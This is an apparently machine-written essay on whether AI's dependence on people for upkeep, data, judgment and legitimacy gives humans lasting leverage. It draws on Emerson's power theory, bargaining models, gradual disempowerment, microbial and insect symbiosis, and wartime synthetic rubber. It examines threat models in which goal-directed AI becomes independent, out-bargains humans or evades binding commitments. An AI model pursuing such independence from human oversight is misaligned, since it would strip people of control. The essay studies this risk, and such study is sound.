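# Whether AI's dependence on people gives people lasting leverage

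## Dependence, leverage and replacement

Artificial intelligence systems today depend on people. Technicians build and repair the computers that run them, people write the text and label the images that developers train them on, experts judge their output, and legislatures and courts give their operators permission to act. But being needed does not by itself give someone a say in decisions. A restaurant needs someone to wash the dishes every night, but that person does not choose the menu. AI's dependence on people is therefore not enough to support the hopeful conclusion, drawn by economists, lawyers and writers on AI risk, that people will keep a say in what AI systems and their owners do.

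A human-supplied function is anything that an AI system or its operator needs and now gets from people. Four such functions come up often: physical upkeep, data, judgment and legitimacy. The most direct argument concerns upkeep. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rational AI would cooperate with humans because AI systems would lose their electricity if humans died out, while humans can live well without AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has defended a narrower version that covers only AI systems with long-term goals. A commenter on the post replied that a capable enough AI would not need humans. That reply assumes self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the industry and robots to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

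In daily practice, AI depends on people for data and judgment. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, described how people select, clean and label training data, score a model's answers so that developers can improve it, and decide what the model is for and which safeguards it has. AI also depends on people for legitimacy, which covers legal authority and public consent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, appeals to legitimacy when answering the objection that its proposals would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that the remedy is political, because humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

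*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues on economic grounds that people stay indispensable, and keep bargaining power at work and in politics, when machines complement them by helping them do things they could not do before. If machines substitute for people instead, workers lose that power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. The argument leaves open whether AI will complement people or substitute for them.

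### Why institutions have served people

The opposing worry extends well beyond wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly produce outcomes that people want. People secure some of these outcomes explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting. The rest arise implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen it missing.

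Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, make it available to a customer, who has money to spend mainly because they also do useful work. In the United States, according to figures the paper cites, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and they lose most of their influence as consumers. Unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens.

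"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing their participation. This would not require a machine revolt or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and governments that insist on it fall behind their rivals. People also cannot rely on one institution to protect them from another. If AI takes people's wages and the state replaces them with a stipend, the state gains economic leverage over its citizens just as it needs them less. People might grow richer while deciding less and less or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run industries can use these resources more profitably.

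How much of this should one believe? The argument runs on mechanisms and historical illustration, and it contains no measurement of how much institutional good behaviour came from dependence and how much from law, habit or conviction. Even the 60% figure is shakier than it looks, since Brynjolfsson reports growing evidence that labour's share is falling. (That hurts the claim of stability more than it hurts the argument, which only needs the share to be large.)

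A bigger disagreement is about whether AI differs from earlier machines. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and jet engines made each pilot far more productive and led airlines to employ more of them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work to move into, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan argue that the technology's direction isn't fixed. They say developers choose whether to build systems that replace people or systems that work with them, and that too much research money currently goes to replacement. They may well be right that developers have this choice, but most of the people who depend on the outcome have no part in making it.

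Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out opposition. It describes feedback that worsens the problem and almost none that checks it. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. The objection seems a fair reason to expect a less smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a different outcome, since Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. To change the outcome, protest has to produce rules that keep AI from replacing people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

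*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of AI, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the human members of those teams mostly pass along values that are not their own, the work will reflect people less even while it still needs them, and counting the humans involved will not reveal the change.

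### Emerson's account of power

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962). Emerson argued that power is a property of a relation and criticized researchers for treating it as an attribute of a person. X may dominate Y and still take orders from Z, so the statement "X has power" is empty unless it specifies over whom.

Emerson then tied power to dependence. Let D(B on A) stand for B's dependence on A. It rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls with how easily B can reach those goals elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. Power is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and the central equation is

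P(A over B) = D(B on A).

Emerson used the words "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional" but left the exact function to empirical work, so readers should rely only on the direction of each effect. A home builder depends on a lender more when the builder badly wants the house, and less when other lenders are available.

One of Emerson's illustrations also applies to AI. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now depends on B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate. If A is a developer, B a human expert and the third child a new model, the expert loses power without doing anything worse.

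By the same logic, being important is different from being hard to replace. Emerson asked whether people value a physicist over a plumber because physics matters more, or because physicists are scarcer and cost more to obtain, and concluded that scarcity was decisive. This weakens much of the reassurance that people will keep their leverage over AI, since showing that a function is vital to AI does not show that the people who perform it are hard to replace.

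The weaker side in an unequal relation also has reason to change it. It can lose interest in what the stronger side provides, get it elsewhere, give the stronger side a greater stake in the relation by granting it status, or form a coalition that cuts off the stronger side's alternatives. When the operator of an AI system depends on a group of people, it can use the first two options by redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them or by buying from someone else. People who can see this happening to them can respond by forming a coalition.

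Emerson's definition of dependence already accounts for the dependent side's alternatives, which is why he can equate one side's dependence with the other's power. People who say that AI depends on humans usually mean only that AI systems would suffer if humans stopped supporting them. Here, dependence is the loss one side would suffer if the other stopped supplying a function, and leverage is the ability to change what the dependent side does by threatening to withhold that function. Dependence can fail to produce leverage in many ways.

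### What leverage requires

The function has to matter, to begin with. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain over one unit of resources between the human population and the AI population. A number θ measures the AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that would survive without human support. If the AI's goals give no weight to human welfare, human cooperation is worth at most 1 − θ of its output, and it will concede at most that share. People, for their part, need some share x to be as well off as they were before AI, and a further minimum m keeps human labour and institutions running. A deal that leaves both sides better off exists only if

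θ < 1 − (the larger of x and m).

This is more generous than it may look. In the payoff function Mohseni uses, x is 1 divided by the factor by which AI raises the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI makes those resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them. If m is also no more than a tenth, people and the AI can still strike a good deal until the AI is 90% independent.

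People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Mohseni also gives the AI side a degree of bargaining power, which stands for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed. As that power approaches its maximum, the human payoff falls to the higher of what people would have if talks broke down and what the bare minimum m gives them. Either can be less than what they had before AI, even when the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni explicitly assumes, rather than shows, that independence and bargaining power grow with capability.

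To have leverage, suppliers must also be able to withhold the function, and some cannot. A function is leaky if its producer cannot stop others from benefiting. The Black Queen hypothesis in biology describes this kind of dependence. It holds that organisms lose a function that takes resources to maintain when their neighbours' activity already provides it. An organism that leaks a nutrient may have no leverage over neighbours that would die without it, because it cannot withhold the nutrient.

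Leverage also depends on whether people act together. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy the input it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had with no agreement, however much the AI depends on the input, because the groups underbid one another. An individual electrician gains nothing from an AI's dependence on electricians if another will do the job for the same fee. Emerson's remedy was to form coalitions, and his example was Marx's call to the workers of the world. A current Economic Policy Institute brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, makes the same case for employees whose employers are bringing in AI. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* cites Amazon as a model of a firm that combined people with machines instead of replacing them. In response, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025)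 asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. If they have little, complementing a machine isn't enough to give workers leverage.

A coalition that can stop work must also be able to hold out longer than the buyer. Emerson's paper does not cover endurance, but the problem is familiar from strikes, where a worker with a month's savings may face a company with a year's cash. Finally, there must be no close substitute, where closeness depends on both its price and how long it would take to put in place.

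### How dependence ends

A substitute often replaces the party that others depend on. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, a case that Mohseni uses against the idea that useful partners are safe. A supplier also loses leverage when another person, in another country or on another contract, can take their place, although people as a whole still hold whatever leverage there is.

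A supplier can lose leverage without being replaced if a redesign removes the need for what they supply. Brynjolfsson imagines Jeff Bezos automating bookshops by replacing cashiers with robots, which would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead sold books online, with no tills at all, so the price of cashier robots would not have warned cashiers about the threat to their jobs. The equivalent in public life is a procedure that no longer waits for a human decision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), an openly speculative paper set around 2049, describes institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and gradually bypass it, until people keep their votes and formal authority but decisions are made elsewhere. The paper gives no evidence that this has happened, but the mechanism does not require a machine that matches human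 judgment, because an institution can simply stop asking for that judgment.

A stockpile can defeat a refusal even while the underlying need remains. A power station with six months of coal in the yard can outlast a three-month strike. Knowledge can be stockpiled too. Brynjolfsson points out that know-how inside someone's head gives that person income and a voice in decisions, because nobody can take it away and own it. Once someone writes it down or digitises it, others can own it, transfer it and concentrate it. They can also keep using the record after its author stops working. Experts who document what they know for an AI developer are in effect building a stockpile that the developer can draw on if the experts later refuse to help.

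### Whose leverage

Much of the optimistic literature conflates AI systems' dependence on people with AI owners' dependence on other people. The two sound similar but give leverage to different people.

If an AI system is a tool with no goals of its own, a threat to withhold repairs puts no pressure on the system, and only the company that owns it can give in. In Mohseni's terms, the second party to the bargain is then the people who control the AI, and what matters is whether they care about everyone else, rather than whether the AI cares about humans. If the system instead pursues its own goals, its owners are among its suppliers, and perhaps the best placed to use that leverage, since they control the chips and the power.

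In both cases the leverage goes to whoever controls an input that the buyer cannot get elsewhere, and that is seldom humanity as a whole. In an example that Mohseni computed, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI has no goodwill, that group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. Proposals to keep AI in check by controlling computing hardware therefore preserve leverage for only some people, and the rest have to hope that those people share. Brynjolfsson has the same concern about a fully automated economy that distributes its proceeds widely, because the recipients could do little if the distribution changed.

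### Price and time: a worked example

A cheap substitute and a quick substitute are different threats, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a function is worth 100 a year to the company that runs an AI system, and people supply it for 20. A machine could do it for 60, and that cost falls by 30% a year.

The price ceiling is the most a supplier can charge before the buyer switches to a substitute. It starts at 60, well below the 100 that the function is worth, and falls as the machine gets cheaper.

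| Years from start | Price ceiling | Room above the current price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 42 | 22 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 14.4 | none |

After about three years, the ceiling falls to what people already charge. From then on, they must accept less or lose the work, even though the function is still worth 100 and the company needs it just as much.

The ceiling assumes that the company switches at leisure, keeping people on until the machine is running. A sudden refusal is another matter. The company loses 100 a year of value and saves 20 in payments, so each year without the function costs it a net 80. What counts now is replacement time, the time it takes to bring a substitute into use at the needed scale after supply stops. If that is two years, the refusal costs the company 160. If it is six months, the cost is 40. (Both figures leave out whatever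 the machine costs once it arrives.)

How much people can permanently raise their price and how much a walkout would cost the company can change independently. If a machine costs only 20 a year but takes two years to install, perhaps because it needs a new building and a permit, people can't permanently raise their price, but a walkout would still cost the company 160. If the machine costs 60 a year and could start tomorrow, people could raise their price by as much as 40, but in a walkout the work would continue without interruption, at a higher cost to the company. Forecasts of AI's falling cost aren't enough to tell which of these situations a given group of workers is in.

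The company's loss also depends on how long the suppliers can hold out and how much the company has stockpiled. If the suppliers run out of savings after three months, the company loses 20 whether the machine takes six months or two years to arrive. If the suppliers can hold out indefinitely but the company has stockpiled six months' worth of the function, it loses 120 instead of 160 when the machine takes two years, and nothing when it takes six months, ignoring the cost of the stockpile. A strike is weaker still if the company sees it coming, because the company can order the machine early.

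Suppliers in this position have leverage for a couple of years, and how long they benefit from it depends largely on how they are paid. A higher yearly price lasts only until the most they can charge falls below it. A lump sum, a share of ownership or a binding right would outlast the leverage that won it. But such terms are hard to enforce, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni analyses a two-period version of this problem, in which people can halt the move to more independent AI after the first period. If they expect to do badly later, they halt, even where continuing on agreed terms would have left both sides better off. A commitment to the later terms would avoid that loss, but it has to bind a party that may one day be able to outwit whoever enforces it. People are most likely to get an effective commitment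 while they can still halt the move.

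## Microbes that rely on helpers and insects that changed partners

Bacteria depend on one another but can't make threats or promises, so they show what dependence leads to without bargaining. *Prochlorococcus*, a genus of ocean bacteria, is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. Yet it has very little defence against hydrogen peroxide, which forms when sunlight acts on organic matter dissolved in seawater. A few hours of sun can produce enough peroxide in sterile seawater to kill a pure culture. *Prochlorococcus* thrives in the open ocean because other microbes, which biologists call helpers, break the peroxide down.

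### Why organisms drop a function they need

*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains how this kind of reliance can evolve without cooperation. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which the queen of spades carries as many penalty points as all the other cards together. Players try to avoid it, but someone always ends up with it. In biology, the queen stands for a function that the community needs, that burdens the organisms that perform it, and whose benefits leak to others.

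Breaking down peroxide fits this description. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that destroys the peroxide inside it also lowers the level in the surrounding water. The enzyme that breaks peroxide down, catalase-peroxidase, contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in parts of the ocean.

Suppose a mutation deletes the gene for this enzyme. The mutant then needs less iron to build a new cell. If Q(A) is the iron in an ancestral cell and Q(M) the iron in a mutant cell, the benefit of the loss is

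B = (Q(A) − Q(M)) / Q(A).

For *Prochlorococcus*, Morris and colleagues put B at about 0.2%, a small advantage that compounds. They calculated that in a population of 10²⁵ cells doubling once a day, the mutant's descendants would make up 99% of the population in under 125 years if nothing worked against them.

Against this saving stands a cost, because the mutant now relies on its neighbours for protection. Let K be the rate of peroxide removal that a cell needs to grow at full speed, and k the rate it actually benefits from. Apart from any activity the mutant has left, k is a sum over all the strains in the water, each weighted by how common it is, how fast it removes peroxide and how much of that activity benefits others. For a mutant that could not grow at all without protection, the cost is the shortfall:

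C = (K − k) / K.

The mutant spreads as long as B is greater than C. With a saving of 0.2%, the mutant benefits only if it gets more than 99.8% of the protection it needs. So a tiny saving can leave a lineage completely dependent on others, but only where they already supply almost all the protection it needs.

As mutants replace cells that removed peroxide, k falls and C rises. The mutants stop spreading when C reaches B, because there are then too few helpers for further loss to be an advantage. If the mutant and its ancestor are the only strains present, they eventually coexist at equal growth rates. If unrelated microbes supply enough protection without competing with either strain, the mutant drives its ancestor to extinction. Morris and colleagues call the remaining helpers "passive players", which may simply have been the slowest to change.

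Morris and colleagues inferred that *Prochlorococcus* had lost the gene from its family tree, since most of its relatives still have it. Nobody observed that loss, but similar losses have occurred in laboratory evolution. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (Hesse and O'Brien, 2024) describes an experiment in which the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grew in a medium containing amino acids, and strains that could no longer make their own appeared in fewer than 2,000 generations. Researchers still dispute how common such dependence is in nature. Most bacterial species won't grow alone in a laboratory, which may mean that they need their neighbours or only that researchers don't yet know how to grow them.

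### A need for the function, whoever performs it

Since k is a total, it doesn't matter which helpers contribute to it. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (Calfee, Bowden and Zinser, 2025) tested whether competitors could protect *Prochlorococcus*. The researchers raised the peroxide in laboratory seawater to a level typical of rainfall at sea. The *Prochlorococcus* population fell a hundredfold when alone, but its losses were about ten times smaller with *Synechococcus*, a rival photosynthetic bacterium. Two kinds of tiny algae also gave partial protection in tests at higher concentrations.

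None of these rivals protected *Prochlorococcus* as well as *Alteromonas*, a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and was already known as a helper. *Alteromonas* removed the peroxide within a day and prevented the losses entirely, partly because it was present in larger numbers. Speed matters because 12 hours at the higher concentrations is enough to kill about 99% of *Prochlorococcus* cells. The rivals could also remove the peroxide, but they took days, which was too slow to save most of the population.

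Peroxide also passes through cell membranes unusually easily. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) studied amino acids, which mostly cannot. They used three strains of *E. coli*, each missing a gene it needed to make one amino acid. They mixed each strain with ordinary cells in tiny growth chambers, with one mutant for every nine ordinary cells, and filmed the cells as they divided.

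When the mutants had only leaked amino acids, they took about three hours to double, compared with about one hour for the ordinary cells. When the researchers added the missing amino acid to the medium, the mutants doubled in 46 minutes and the ordinary cells in 50. Losing the ability to make the amino acid therefore sped up growth, but only when the amino acid was plentiful. The mutants also competed with one another for leaked amino acids. Each 10% rise in the share of mutants in a cell's immediate neighbourhood was associated with a 7 to 12% fall in mutant growth.

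Ramesh and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to their measurements and estimated that about 25 times as much leakage would have been enough. Nobody has yet tested this by raising the leakage that much. The experiments also left out dying cells, which spill their contents into the surroundings. In the sea, viruses kill an estimated 20 to 40% of bacteria every day. The study narrows the Black Queen hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because Morris and colleagues had said from the start that the mutant's success depends on supply.

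### Indispensable helpers without leverage

*Synechococcus* would probably do better if *Prochlorococcus* died, because the two compete for scarce nutrients. But it protects *Prochlorococcus* by breaking down peroxide, and if it stopped, the peroxide would harm *Synechococcus* too. So *Synechococcus* has no leverage, however much *Prochlorococcus* depends on it.

Hesse and O'Brien borrow a comparison to explain why this isn't cooperation. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants don't produce it for the beetles' sake. Some of what people supply to AI is also leaky, and published text is the obvious candidate. Repair work isn't leaky, because it stops when technicians stay home, so the Black Queen hypothesis gives no reason to think that technicians lack leverage.

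One could also infer from the theory that dependence on a helper lasts only until a supplier that takes fewer resources to keep appears, though Morris and colleagues do not claim this. Their equations give the inference some support, because a new strain that contributes enough to k makes the old helpers dispensable. But *Prochlorococcus* gives up nothing in return for its protection, so no other supplier could require less. A better test needs partners that take resources to keep.

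### Insects that replaced their inherited bacteria

Many insects live on plant sap, which lacks nutrients they need but cannot make. They get these nutrients from symbiotic bacteria or fungi that live inside their bodies and pass from mother to offspring. The insects house and feed these symbionts in return.

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compiled experiments on 106 partnerships to measure how much many kinds of hosts lose when researchers remove their bacteria. Removing bacteria that supply nutrients cut hosts' fitness (measures such as survival and fertility) by 61% on average when the bacteria were inherited, and by 19% when hosts picked them up from their surroundings. Among the 54 partnerships of known age, hosts in older ones were not significantly more dependent.

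By this measure few partners look safer than *Buchnera*, the bacterium that has supplied aphids with amino acids for about 200 million years. Aphids that lose it to antibiotics grow abnormally, fail to reproduce and die early. Yet some aphids have replaced it, though *Unity Makes Strength* (Gil and Latorre, 2019) reports only two documented cases. A yeast-like fungus supplies the nutrients in one Asian group, and another bacterium, *Skilesia*, supplies them in the genus *Geopemphigus*. Bacteria that work alongside *Buchnera* have been replaced more often, at least six times in one aphid subfamily that relies on a second bacterium.

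Planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects, have changed partners more freely. Their ancestors carried two bacteria, *Vidania* and *Sulcia*. In *Variable organization of symbiont-containing tissue across planthoppers hosting different heritable endosymbionts* (2023), Michalik, Castillo Franco and colleagues examined 44 species from 15 families. They found *Vidania* in 77% of the species, *Sulcia* in 66%, and fungi in those that had lost both. Earlier surveys found lower shares (58% and 41% in one), so the figures depend a good deal on which species researchers collect. The shares also don't show how many times planthoppers replaced a partner, since related species can inherit a single ancient loss.

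Some planthoppers have lost *Sulcia* without gaining another nutrient supplier. Michalik and colleagues suggest that diet may explain this, because the young of these species are thought to feed on fungi, which may be a more balanced food than sap. If that is right, these insects lost *Sulcia* because they no longer needed the nutrients it supplied, and no better supplier had to replace it.

The usual explanation for replacement is that the old partner's genome decays. Only a few bacteria pass from each mother to her young, and they have no contact with outside bacteria that could supply working genes. Harmful mutations therefore accumulate by chance, and useful genes are lost for good. (In *Prochlorococcus*, by contrast, natural selection favours the loss.) The *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid can no longer make the amino acid tryptophan on its own. It carries out the first step, and a second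 bacterium, *Serratia*, completes the rest. Each has become necessary to the other, though biologists at first suspected that *Serratia* was replacing *Buchnera*.

So the insects support only part of the inference about cheaper suppliers. Hosts do replace partners they badly need, but the evidence suggests this happens mostly because the existing partner gets worse, with little sign of newcomers offering the same service for less. Gil and Latorre describe a study of the aphid genus *Cinara* that found no link between gaining a new partner and expanding into new habitats. The study proposed genetic decay or competition among the bacteria as the cause of the replacements. A sheltered position seems to contribute to the existing partner's decline, and *Skilesia*'s genome already shows signs of the same decay. People may likewise lose skills that machines exercise for them, but that loss would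 come from lack of practice and be much easier to reverse.

### The *Sodalis* experiment

Biologists had reconstructed most replacements from family trees, long after they happened. Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues watched the early stages of one in the saw-toothed grain beetle (*Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, 2026). The beetle's inherited bacterium, *Shikimatogenerans*, supplies a raw material for tyrosine, which the beetle uses to harden and darken its outer shell.

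The researchers injected female beetles with about 6,000 cells of another bacterium, *Sodalis praecaptivus*, which carried a fluorescent protein so they could track it. Control beetles received salt water. *Sodalis* spread through the body, reached the ovaries and passed to offspring with an efficiency of about 94%. It also entered the organs that house the native bacterium.

In the first generation of offspring, the native bacterium's numbers were still normal on average, but its cells were misshapen wherever *Sodalis* was plentiful, and two of the twelve infected beetles examined had no trace of it. By the third generation, all six infected insects examined had lost it, while the controls kept theirs. The beetles had mounted a strong immune response to *Sodalis*. The native bacterium barely reacted, and none of its genes doubled or halved in activity. Its shrunken genome has no recognisable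 genes for regulating other genes.

The injected females produced far fewer larvae than the controls, and almost none of them survived the 80 days of observation, compared with about 80% of the controls. Infected offspring had paler shells, a sign that they were short of tyrosine. According to Krüsemer and colleagues, a newcomer fully replaces an old partner only if it persists in its host, passes to offspring, displaces the old partner and provides a net benefit. *Sodalis* met the first three requirements but did not provide a net benefit.

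The result is evidence against the idea that a partner is safe until something better comes along. *Sodalis* was worse for the beetle than the native bacterium, but it won because it could outcompete that bacterium inside the beetle's body. But six insects is a small sample. These beetles can also live without their native bacterium in a laboratory, so the experiment does not show what would happen if losing the partner killed the host, which would leave the newcomer with nowhere to live. A deliberate replacement can also go better. Krüsemer and colleagues cite earlier work on maize weevils in which researchers engineered *Sodalis* to secrete tyrosine and used it to take over the native bacterium's role.

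### Kept without control

Some partners do become permanent. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the usable energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into other cells and came to pass only from parent to offspring. Fisher and colleagues treat this as an extreme example of the dependence they measured. Mitochondria have lasted for well over a billion years, and animals cannot live without them. But mitochondria cannot survive outside a cell, and genes in the cell's nucleus now encode nearly all their proteins, so although being irreplaceable has kept them in the cell, it has not given them control over it.

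Two evolutionary biologists, Rainey and Hochberg, have suggested that people might enter a partnership of this kind with AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that humans and AI could come to function as a single unit on which natural selection acts. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative but see early signs of it. AI systems already influence whom people meet as partners and what jobs they get. People also train AI that then changes how people behave, and many would find it increasingly hard to manage without it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, draws on their work to sketch a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the information hub.

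Hochberg says there that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many great evolutionary transitions took away the parts' autonomy and produced more complex and stable wholes. That is true of cells, but it is weak reassurance for people, because a whole can be stable while its parts fare badly, and people would have roughly the mitochondrion's job in this division of labour. Rainey and Hochberg see a different danger, that AI might begin to evolve on its own and become uncontrollable.

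According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), the proposal also requires children to inherit the interactions with AI that affect their parents' survival and reproduction. Rainey thought this quite feasible, because parents' devices could copy their algorithms to the children's devices. Families do not do this today. Developers typically update one model for millions of users at once, which leaves little inherited difference between households for selection to act on. People would have to start passing on their algorithms, and they could decline.

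### Foresight, bargaining and law

That ability to decline is where the comparison with microbes starts to fail. The ancestors of *Prochlorococcus* could not weigh a small saving in iron against permanent reliance on their neighbours. People can see a dependence coming and take steps to avoid it, for instance by maintaining a manual procedure after a machine has taken over. But foresight also helps whoever wants to replace a partner. Aphids had to wait for a suitable fungus or bacterium to turn up by chance, whereas a company can look for a substitute. Slow replacement in insects is therefore no evidence that replacing people would be slow.

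Microbes cannot bargain either. A helper cannot ask for anything in return, and helpers cannot agree to stop helping. People can do both if they can withhold what they supply, and they can also change whether they can withhold it. For example, a stranger can physically copy a published novel, but copyright lets the author demand payment.

A legislature can forbid a substitute for human workers, delay it or reserve particular jobs for people, whereas an insect has no comparable way to protect its native bacteria from *Sodalis*. Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend less on the technology than on what societies and governments do.

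## Natural rubber and dock labour: two suppliers facing a substitute

Buyers who could look for a substitute often wait until supply fails. In the 1930s the United States bought nearly all its rubber from plantations in Southeast Asia. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942, and by April they had cut off 97% of the American supply. About 70% of the country's rubber went into tyres, for which no other material was suitable. By 1944, American factories were making 670,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year.

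*The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) argues that synthetic rubber came late, cost far more than it had to and never ended the shortage, though popular accounts treat it as a miracle of wartime industry.

### The rubber shortage year by year

In April 1942 the country held 634,000 long tons of natural rubber (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), enough for less than ten months at the 1941 rate of use. To save tyres, the government imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol nationwide, even though petrol was plentiful. Rubber consumption fell by half in 1942.

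The stock and consumption figures below come from Field, and those for GR-S, the general-purpose synthetic rubber used in tyres, come from the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website. From 1942, consumption includes synthetic rubber, and from 1943, stocks are year-end figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Natural rubber in stock (long tons) | Rubber consumed (long tons) | GR-S made (tons) |
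|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 126,000 | 591,000 | – |
| 1941 | – | 781,000 | – |
| 1942 | 634,000 (April peak) | 394,000 | 3,700 |
| 1943 | 140,000 | 489,000 | 182,000 |
| 1944 | 94,000 | 711,000 | 670,000 |
| 1945 | 45,000 | – | 756,000 |

Output of the synthetic rubber GR-S grew about 180-fold in two years, yet stocks of natural rubber kept falling because manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product. By 1944 they had more synthetic than they could use and too little natural rubber to mix with it. The War Production Board forecast that if the United States had to invade Japan, it would run out of natural rubber in 1946, and then nobody could have made aircraft tyres. A cut-off can also do great damage before the substitute is ready. Field argues that the shortage probably made an Allied landing in France impossible in 1943, a year before D-Day.

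### Did the cut-off speed up the search?

Many people had seen the danger. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, warned that losing the sea route to Southeast Asia would soon leave the United States short of rubber. Before the United States entered the war, *Time* reported that Japan might seize the region that supplied 98% of American rubber, and that synthetics were the most promising solution. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1958), a study for the US Senate, dates a first small stockpiling programme to 1939.

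Chemists also knew how to make the substitute. Germany had an advanced synthetic rubber industry, and the tyre companies Goodrich and Goodyear had developed their own versions. But nobody in America had made butadiene, the main ingredient of GR-S, in bulk. The gas had no other commercial use, so there were no existing plants to take over. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted to make it from petroleum by an untested process. It could also be made from alcohol, in simpler plants.

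A programme on Standard's lines had reached the planning stage by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to waste public money on expensive plants. His office claimed the existing stockpile would last three years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant.

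Synthetic rubber production expanded much faster once the supply of natural rubber stopped. The Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed in 1942, called for another 140,000 long tons of yearly GR-S capacity on top of existing plans. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, builders began work on the rubber-making units at the town of Institute in August 1942, and the plant shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men worked there around the clock. Butadiene production took longer to establish. The first plant was not complete until April 1943, and the three largest petroleum-based plants did not start until 1944. Alcohol-based plants made about three-quarters of all the butadiene produced up to D-Day.

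The cut-off of natural rubber sped up the switch to synthetic rubber, but mainly by releasing money and materials for a process that chemists already understood. Its separate effect is hard to isolate because it coincided with the United States' entry into the war, when the government was mobilising the rest of the economy. Urgency helped much less with guayule, a desert shrub that yields natural rubber. Congress voted $45 million for it in March 1942, but guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it had yielded much.

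The 1920s were a milder test. A cartel scheme, the Stevenson Plan, restricted supply and pushed up the price of rubber, and American alarm peaked in 1925. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone began planting in Liberia in 1926, and Henry Ford began in the Amazon in 1928. Field doesn't show that the high price caused either venture, but mentions of guayule in American print rose and fell with the price of rubber. Then the Depression made rubber cheap, and Eisenhower's proposal to subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule was not adopted. Low prices protected the growers better than any threat could have, because buyers had no reason to prepare alternatives.

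Preparing late was expensive. The government's 51 plants cost about $700 million to build and some $2 million a day to run. Field estimates that construction and two years of operation cost slightly over $2 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project. He estimates that buying and storing enough extra natural rubber before the war to replace all the wartime synthetic would have cost $780 million. That assumes the government could have bought another 1.34 million long tons, more than the country imported in all of 1941, at no more than 20 cents a pound. Jones believed that aggressive buying would only make growers hold out for higher prices. Field replies that growers had a lot of idle capacity. He is probably right that the government could have built a much bigger stockpile, but it is more doubtful that it could have done so at that price.

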